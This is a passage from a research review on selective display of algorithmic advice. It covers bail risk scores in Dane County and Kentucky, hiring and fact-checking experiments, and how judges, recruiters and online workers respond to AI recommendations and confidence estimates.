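This doesn't rule out a modest benefit. In the paper's supporting information, Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for the difference, so the data are compatible with a change of about seven points either way. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The gains from selective display on emails and images were a point or two, which a trial of that size would be even less likely to detect.

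The full trial also found little effect. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report new arrests in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. They think the most likely reasons are that the scores predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deters very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the type of bail. Weak deterrence could explain why crime didn't fall. It can't explain why Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy, because they compare each decision with what the person would do on a signature bond. That result suggests that the scores were poor or that judges used them poorly.

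One commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so the trial provides little evidence about judges in general. He told Greiner and colleagues that he would be "astonished" if the printout had no effect. He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores when he didn't have them. If so, he had some of the printout's help even in hearings without one, and the trial would understate its effect. A policy of hiding some scores would have the same problem, since a judge who has seen hundreds of them may still rely on what they learned when a score is hidden.

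### Whether judges respond like online workers

Seeing the model's answer reduced disagreement with it by 20% among the online participants studied by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. The effect on the commissioner in Dane County was similar, with disagreement falling from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases, a 19% reduction. The match is partly luck, because the true reduction for the commissioner could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, but it gives no reason to think that judges defer to algorithms much more than laypeople do.

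Judges may also tire of constant advice, as Noti and Chen suspected their participants did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk assessment tools in courts and cite evidence that the influence of the tools' recommendations fell over time. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

It is harder to say whether judges are more accurate than online workers. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared online workers' predictions about 1,022 offenders in Pennsylvania with the real judges' decisions about whether to incarcerate them. They couldn't tell which group was more accurate, whether or not the workers had an algorithm's help. The comparison is also rough, because the workers predicted rearrest while the judges chose a punishment.

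### The outcomes that nobody sees

The main obstacle in all such comparisons is the selective labels problem. A court learns whether someone would have stayed out of trouble only if it releases that person. A 2024 version of the Dane County paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge had no printout:

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Cases | Does the outcome show who was right? |
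|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Yes, both or neither |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | Yes |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | No |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | No |

The judge and the algorithm disagreed in 284 cases, and in 89 of those nobody can check which was right. Some people pay their bail and go free, but the money at stake may change how they behave, so we can't tell from their conduct what they would have done on a signature bond.

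The 89 might not have behaved like released people with the same age and record, because the judge may have treated them differently for a reason that the data don't contain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. The 195 checkable disagreements are not a fair sample either, because they include only people whom the judge was willing to release. If few of them were arrested again, the algorithm might be too harsh, or the judge could simply have picked out the safe ones.

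### What random assignment recovers

Random assignment makes it possible to measure the effect of the printout without seeing the missing outcomes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 570 |
| Released, new arrest | 190 | 185 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 245 |

With the printout, the judge wrongly released five fewer people. The records don't show how many people on cash bail could safely have been released, so the total number of errors in each group is unknown. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge released ten more of these people with the printout, ten fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail, and the printout prevented 5 + 10 = 15 errors.

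This reasoning works only if the printout affects behaviour solely through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not be true of the Dane County trial. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the scores aloud, so defendants heard them. When someone was supervised, the county office generally used the supervision level recommended on the printout, or its own judgement if the printout gave none. Closer supervision could change how someone behaves, or how often the police catch them, even if the bail decision stayed the same.

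The trial can only set limits on how much better or worse the algorithm alone would do than the judge, because the algorithm never made the decisions. In the 943 cases without a printout, the 89 unknown outcomes could all favour the algorithm or all favour the judge, which leaves a range of 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points. In the cases with a printout, the judge released more of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and their outcomes fill in some of the missing ones. By the published formula, this narrows the range to about 14 points or less.

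That was enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to show that following every recommendation would put more people on unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. If unnecessary bail and a missed arrest are equally bad, the overall comparison is inconclusive. The judge is clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, and no weighting they tried clearly favoured the algorithm. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge. But if unnecessary bail is more than about twice as bad as a missed arrest, releasing everyone on a signature bond would beat the judge on the same analysis, and so would be better than any of these options.

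### Learning when to provide the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial to work out when a judge should see the recommendation. Their method estimates what Giacchetta and colleagues call the value of disclosure, but it works even when many outcomes are missing. With both kinds of error weighted equally, it goes as follows:

1. Score each case 1 if the judge released someone who was then arrested, −1 if the judge released someone who wasn't, and 0 if the judge imposed cash bail.
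2. For each kind of case, subtract the average score without the printout from the average with it. A negative result means that the printout reduced errors. Statistical models of the judge's decisions and of new arrests make these estimates less noisy.
3. Consider only simple rules based on the two risk scores and the violence flag. If a rule shows the recommendation at one level of risk, it must also show it at every higher level.
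4. Choose the rule with the lowest estimated error across all cases.

Suppose that, out of every 100 high-risk defendants, the judge without a printout releases 28 who are arrested again and 42 who aren't. The average score is (28 − 42) / 100 = −0.14. With the printout, the numbers are 20 and 40, and the average is −0.20. The difference is −0.06, or six fewer errors per hundred cases, because the judge makes eight fewer wrong releases but sets two more unnecessary cash bails.

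The chosen rule provides the recommendation only when the violence flag is on and both risk scores are fairly high. In the vast majority of cases, the judge would not see it. The rule would prevent about one error per hundred cases compared with never providing the recommendation.

Even that small gain may not be real. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated it from the same cases they used to choose the rule, so it is probably too high. They also tried the reverse restriction, under which a rule that shows the recommendation at one level of risk must show it at every lower level. The best rule of that kind prevented 0.85 errors per hundred, compared with 1.01 for the rule they chose. Since two opposite restrictions do about equally well, we probably can't tell from the data which cases benefit. The commissioner also said he paid little attention to the violence flag, although the flag could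 still mark cases where the rest of the printout helps.

Based on the published standard error, a trial would need roughly 190,000 cases, far more than this analysis used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement. The analysis does support the weaker conclusion that this judge would have lost little accuracy if the county had withheld most of the recommendations.

### Training a display policy on court records

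Most courts have years of past decisions but no randomised trial. A display policy trained on those decisions would have a serious flaw, because the only useful advice in its training data would be advice to be harsher. To label a case, engineers need to know whether the judge or the algorithm was right, and they can know this only if the judge released the person. In those cases, a recommendation to release merely agrees with the judge, while a recommendation of cash bail proves right if the person is arrested again.

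The training data would contain no cases in which the algorithm could have spared someone unnecessary bail, so the classifier would learn to hide lenient recommendations. Noti and Chen avoided the missing labels by using only defendants whom courts had released. Their policy was therefore not trained on people whom judges had detained, but a court would have to use it for such people too.

The selective labels problem makes it much more important to withhold advice at random for a while. The Dane County method can learn the value of lenient advice, because the effect of that advice shows up as extra successful releases. Where a trial is impossible, researchers can compare judges who hear similar cases but differ in how many people they release. They can then see the outcomes of some people whom lenient judges released and stricter judges would have detained, but not of those whom every judge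 detains.

### Recommendations that shift responsibility

A recommendation can also change what a judge risks with a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied this in Kentucky, where judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended against money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The law didn't change how the court calculated risk. About 90% of cases qualified, but before the law, judges released people without money bail in only 32%.

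Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group, and also looked at defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. In relative terms, release without money bail rose by about 50% among all low- and moderate-risk defendants and by about 40% among those near the line. Some of this increase could have come from the risk level itself, because the law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, the recommendation alone produced a relative increase of 30% to 40% in lenient decisions near the line.

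The clearest evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that their risk was low, so a recommendation gave the judge no new information. Even so, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong. The findings are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, and some may have found it easier to comply, even though a few words were enough. Others may have done what the legislature asked.

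Whichever explanation is right, hiding a recommendation to release could make a judge stricter, even one who would have assessed the risk correctly. The online experiments couldn't detect this effect, because online workers aren't blamed for a defendant's crimes. Records from before judges had recommendations could also be a poor basis for deciding when to show them, because judges who are used to a recommendation protecting them from blame may be more cautious without one than they were before.

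### Judges who override well and judges who don't

Relative accuracy also varies between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm and 10% performed better.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the better judges differed from the others. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions, then gave it details from the case files, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. The details improved its predictions for the better judges but not for the others, which suggests that the better judges used this information consistently. They were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence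 against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, though living elsewhere is a weak predictor of breaking the terms of release.

Hiding the AI's recommendation would help neither the better nor the weaker judges much, even though the difference between them looks like a strong case for adapting the display to each judge. All of these judges had seen the recommendation. The better ones knew when to reject it, so they had little to gain from not seeing it. The weaker ones would have done better to override it less often. Knowing which judges override well would be more useful for deciding whose overrides a court should question than for deciding who sees the recommendation.

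Other studies rank judges and algorithms differently. Rambachan, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because it is a minimum and concerns release decisions in general. Using the same court data, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The Dane County algorithm, a points system designed for use anywhere in the country, showed no such advantage over the judge there. A policy on when to show recommendations therefore has to be tested with the particular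 algorithm and judges involved.

### Information and feedback

The ranking can even reverse when the same kind of people get different information or feedback. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, whose authors include Sharad Goel, reports experiments in which 645 online participants each judged 50 offenders. Some of them learned after every answer whether they had been right. When about half of the offenders were arrested again, people were nearly as accurate as the COMPAS software, with or without feedback. When the question was arrest for a violent crime, which only 11% went on to, the results were very different:

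| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without feedback | 60% |
| People with feedback | 83% |
| COMPAS | 89% |

The researchers told everyone how rare such arrests were, but only those with feedback responded by predicting fewer. Someone who predicted no arrests would also have scored 89%. Feedback therefore seems to have corrected people's general pessimism more than it taught them to pick out dangerous offenders.

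Extra information also widened the gap between people and algorithms. With only age, sex and past arrests, people ranked offenders by risk about as well as the algorithms did. When researchers added facts such as work and drug use to one dataset, the half that people ranked riskiest contained 58% of those who were later imprisoned again, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an existing risk tool, and 80% when ranked by a statistical model given the same facts as the people.

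Judges usually have plenty of information and little feedback, and people did worst compared with algorithms under those conditions. A display policy trained on people who had a few facts and instant feedback would therefore hide too much advice from judges. But every fact in these experiments was relevant to the risk and available to the statistical model. In a courtroom, judges also encounter distractions, which should make their predictions worse, and clues that no database contains, which the best judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues seem to have used.

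### Whether a court may withhold a score

Whether a court can withhold a risk score from a judge depends on local law. Under Wisconsin's bail statute, judges are to consider factors such as the charges, earlier convictions and whether the person has broken the terms of release before, all of which they can do without a score. Dane County withheld the printout from the judge, the prosecutor and the defence in half of its hearings for two and a half years. It then chose to stop, and Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Kentucky's 2011 law, by contrast, required judges to consider the risk level, so a program that hid it would have made them break that rule.

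Even where the law allows it, a display policy would be harder to defend than a randomized trial. A trial gives every defendant the same chance of a hearing with a score, but under a display policy a program would use the details of the case to determine whether the judge sees the score. A defendant with a low score could reasonably object if the judge never saw it. The policy might also unintentionally hide other information. The Dane County printout listed missed court dates and pending cases, which the commissioner found useful and the prosecutor didn't always know about. A court trying selective display could leave those facts on the page and remove only the scores and the recommendation.

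## Hiring and fact-checking: designing advice around how people respond to it

Judges in Kentucky became more lenient even when a recommendation gave them no new information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modeled this kind of influence and used the model to work out when a system should withhold its recommendation.

### When overriding advice is costly

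In the model, the person and the organisation agree on which decisions are good, but the person faces an extra penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation. A hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm also recommended the candidate, and a doctor who departs from a recommended procedure may fear a lawsuit. The penalty could also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and here they measure the loss against the outcome they would have had by following the advice.

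Decision-makers are often penalized more for one kind of error than for another. A judge, for example, is more likely to face an outcry for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining them.

This is one of the paper's examples, with a penalty filled in. A judge and an AI each have one piece of evidence about a defendant, scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The true risk of a new crime is the average of the two scores. Since the AI doesn't have the judge's evidence, its risk estimates run from 25% to 75%. A wrong release and a wrong detention each carry a loss of 1, and the judge loses 2 more for a wrong release if the AI put the risk above 50%.

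If the true risk is *p*, the judge's expected loss is 3*p* for releasing a defendant against the AI's advice and 1 − *p* for detaining them. The judge therefore releases only if *p* is below 25%. But whenever the AI's estimate is above 50%, its evidence score is above 0.5, so the average of the two scores is above 25%. The judge therefore detains everyone in this group, regardless of their own evidence, and is right exactly as often as the AI. A judge who sees no estimate detains when their own score is above 0.5 and is right 62.5% of the time.

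| AI's risk estimate | Judge right if estimate shown | Judge right if estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 62.5% |

Hiding the estimate helps when the AI is only slightly above 50%, because a judge who sees it gives up useful evidence and gains almost nothing. At 70%, the AI's evidence is more useful than what the judge gives up.

The system can't hide only the estimates just above 50%, though. A judge who knew the rule would infer raised risk from a missing estimate, and the penalty might come back. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore hide estimates on both sides of 50%, so that a missing estimate doesn't suggest either high or low risk. In this example, hiding every estimate between 40% and 60% raises overall accuracy from 64.6% to just under 66%. A judge who faced no penalty and saw every estimate would reach 66.7%.

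This gives some justification for the crude rule of hiding advice whenever the AI's confidence is low. But the whole gain comes from the penalty for overriding the AI, and most of the experiments suggest the opposite problem, that people rely on advice too little. Online workers have little to fear from overriding an algorithm, so their behaviour doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that the model applies mainly to institutions that punish overrides. Such an institution could also stop punishing overrides instead of hiding advice.

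### What the same person would have decided

A later paper by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, makes no assumption about why people follow advice. It considers "potential decisions", meaning what the same manager would decide about the same applicant if the algorithm recommended hiring, if it recommended rejection, and if it made no recommendation. The manager makes only one of these three decisions. Economists use the same approach to analyse trials in which some people don't take the treatment assigned to them.

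The potential decisions sort cases into four groups. For an applicant whom the manager would hire if told nothing, they look like this:

| Manager's response | If told to reject | If told to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | Hires | Hires |
| Complies | Rejects | Hires |
| Defies | Hires | Rejects |
| Changes course after any advice | Rejects | Rejects |

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the last two groups are empty, so advice can push a decision only in the direction it recommends. This seems reasonable unless the algorithm is so bad that defying it makes sense.

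A recommendation then changes a decision only when the manager follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. In an invented example, 100 applicants look identical to the algorithm, and 60 of them are good. The manager alone would hire 70, of whom 50 are good, and reject 30, of whom 10 are good. That makes 70 right decisions, made up of 50 good hires and 20 correct rejections. The algorithm's best guess is to hire all 100, which would be right 60 times.

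A recommendation to hire doesn't change the decision for the 70 applicants whom the manager would hire anyway. If the manager follows it for all of the other 30, the company gains 10 good employees and 20 bad ones, and the number of right decisions falls from 70 to 60. If the manager follows it for only 12, and 8 of those are good, the number rises to 70 + 8 − 4 = 74. The value of disclosure depends on how many of the applicants whose outcomes change are good, which the algorithm's accuracy over all 100 applicants doesn't show.

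Nobody can identify that group from records of people working without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest a cautious rule that needs only those records. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule is: recommend hiring a type of applicant if most of the ones managers reject are good, recommend rejection if most of the ones they hire are bad, and otherwise give no recommendation. They prove that this can't make decisions worse on average if two conditions hold. First, people must be at least as willing to change a wrong decision as a right one. Second, when the system gives no recommendation or they ignore it, they must decide at least as well as they would without any system. The hospital experiment casts doubt on the second condition, since clinicians left more patients untreated when the AI withheld its predictions than when they had no AI.

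### The hiring experiment

In an experiment with 1,083 online participants, McLaughlin and Spiess tested several ways of giving advice. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. An applicant's role and personality type together determined whether the applicant was good. Participants saw only the role, and the algorithm saw only the type, which was a letter from A to E. A chart showed participants how good applicants were distributed across roles and types. All engineers were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. The best decisions based on either the role or the type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

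One algorithm, called Predictive, gave its own best guess for each type. Another, called Complementary, left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them whatever it recommended. The two differ only on type E, where good applicants outnumber bad ones only because of the engineers. Each algorithm also had a version that gave no advice on types B and C. McLaughlin and Spiess call these Triage and Complementary Triage.

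| Algorithm | Recommends rejecting | Recommends hiring | Silent on | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | All | 69.5% |
| Predictive | A | B, C, D, E | | 76.2% |
| Triage | A | D, E | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | A, E | B, C, D | | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage | A, E | D | B, C | 80.1% |

Comparing Predictive with Triage isolates the effect of selective display, because the only difference is that Triage gives no advice on types B and C. Withholding that advice raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Withholding advice on the same types from the Complementary algorithm lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance. So withholding helped when the advice was the algorithm's best guess on its own, but not when its designers had already allowed for what participants knew. Changing the advice on one type improved accuracy more than hiding it on two.

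A drawback of changing the advice is that the Complementary algorithm recommends rejecting type E applicants, even though they are more likely than not to be good. Noti and Chen kept their risk model separate from their display policy to avoid slanting advice in this way. In the hiring experiment, the screen showed participants exactly which types led to which recommendation, so nobody was misled. But a manager using a real hiring tool might not know that its designers expect them to overrule it for engineers.

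Many participants were confused even though the algorithm was so simple. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between the algorithms were clearer among those who got every question right. A perfectly rational participant using Complementary Triage would have made one mistake in 25 decisions, but real participants made about five.

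The experiment also shows a danger in building a policy from separate results. McLaughlin and Spiess created Triage by picking, for each personality type, the message from whichever group had been most accurate on that type. If people responded to a given message the same way under every algorithm, Triage should have scored at least as well as any of the others, but it scored almost three points below Complementary. The most likely explanation is that people's response to one message depends on the other messages the system sends.

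Unlike any employer, the designers also knew exactly what participants knew and how it related to the algorithm's information. The experiment shows what advice can achieve under those conditions, but the Complementary algorithm would be much harder to build with real hiring data.

### One curve for every policy

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a way to compare display policies without testing each one. In their task, people judge whether a statement is true, and the AI gives a calibrated estimate of the probability that it is. To compare policies, they measure *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an estimate of *x*.

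The method assumes that people shown a given number, such as 70%, do equally well whether it is the AI's estimate for that particular statement or the average for a mixed group of statements. If so, the curve predicts the accuracy of any policy, because hiding individual estimates amounts to showing people an average.

To measure the curve, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 Americans judge 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, a leading model at the time. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the curve has these values:

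| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People right | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure, with predictions between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, the AI was more confident, and people would have done better to copy it.

Whether hiding estimates can help depends on the shape of the curve, which is lowest in the middle and rises on both sides. Suppose half the statements have an estimate of 24% and half have 81%. People who see the estimates are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, an average of 76%. If the system hides the estimates, people know only that about 52% of the statements are true, and at that point on the curve they are right roughly 63% of the time. Hiding estimates can raise accuracy only if the curve bulges upwards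 somewhere, for example because people work much harder when they have less to go on. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant sign of a bulge.

Based on these results, the best policy is to let the AI decide the statements it rates below 33% or above 69%, and to let people decide the rest, always showing them the AI's estimate.

### Letting the AI decide its confident cases

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The accuracy figures for the first two policies below include the statements the AI decided.

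| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Every estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for their cases | 74.7% |
| People always | Every estimate | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| People always | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People who saw every estimate scored slightly lower, so there was no complementary performance without automation. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about did achieve complementary performance, beating the AI alone by 1.6 points.

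This is a serious challenge to selective display. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit of combining people with AI came from dividing the cases between them, so a display policy, which changes only what people see, could have improved almost nothing here.

The challenge is stronger with better AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. On its own, the model got 86.4% of the statements right. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people judged every statement and always saw the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Even this comparison may overstate how much people contribute,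 because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked had a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

The fact-checking results are also evidence against selective display when people make every decision. Showing every estimate raised scores by 3.5 points compared with showing none, and no policy that hid estimates did significantly better than showing them all. The three-level signal worked just as well, so people seem to need only a rough idea of the AI's estimate.

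### When a person must decide

But some people, such as judges and doctors, may have to decide every case themselves. For them, the relevant comparison is between ways of showing advice. Advice helped much more in that situation than it did alongside automation, so the choice of how to show it matters more too.

Automation also needs reliable confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate theirs on about 42,000 statements with known answers. A court has no such record for people it has detained, so it can't check whether an AI's high confidence scores for them are justified. If they aren't, a judge who sees the AI's advice may still catch the mistake, but nobody reviews a case that the AI has decided.

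Selective display could still help, because all five policies in the experiment chose what to show from the AI's estimate alone, whereas Noti and Chen's policy also uses the person's initial prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking results suggest how large the gain from using both could be. They fitted a formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's estimates, and it was right 75.3% of the time, about two points more than the people themselves. A display policy would probably not capture all of that gain, because most of the lost accuracy came from people trusting their own evidence too much, which hiding the AI's estimate does not correct. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1.

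Participants also always saw a percentage, even when the system hid the AI's view of the particular statement, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an empty space or an abstention notice, which clinicians may have read as "no disease". Its central assumption also leaves out Noti and Chen's scarcity effect, because it implies that people respond to a 70% estimate the same way however rarely they see one.

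That assumption held up fairly well. Four of the five policies scored within about a point of the predictions from the first stage. The fifth, which gave people only the overall share of true statements, scored 1.6 points higher than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, so hiding the AI's estimates on them lowers scores less than the curve implies. People who saw every estimate also scored slightly lower than predicted, so the measured benefit of showing estimates was 3.5 points rather than the predicted 6.2.

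Given the fact-checking results, always showing the AI's advice is the sensible starting point for an organisation that must keep a person in charge. Selective display is justified only by evidence that advice harms decisions in the particular task, as the Predictive algorithm's advice on types B and C did in the hiring experiment.

### Better AI and less effort

Advice can also do harm by making people work less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a person who can either study a case carefully, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or accept the AI's answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the person and the effort of studying takes away 0.1. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right, the person studies the case, because 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 is more than 0.85. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right, the person accepts its answer, so the more accurate AI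 lowers the accuracy of the decision from 100% to 95%.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job, the first 12 for practice, and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter had no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

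Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, opened more of the information in it and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% AI. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence in each decision. They got more decisions right too, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better advice reduces effort, but weaker evidence that the lost effort outweighs the benefit of the better advice. The groups were also small, with about 40 recruiters in each after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 who failed an attention check.

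Almost all of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice. With the perfect AI, this willingness made them less accurate than less experienced recruiters.

The fact-checkers behaved similarly, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this lost effort hardly affected the quality of the fact-checkers' own evidence, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. For those statements, the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

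If lost effort does matter in some other task, the advice to hide is the advice just convincing enough to stop people from checking, because it does more damage than the most confident advice. In the example above, accepting a verdict that is 91% certain gives up nine points of accuracy, compared with one point for a verdict that is 99% certain. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality but always showed its advice, so whether hiding such advice would get recruiters to look harder remains untested.
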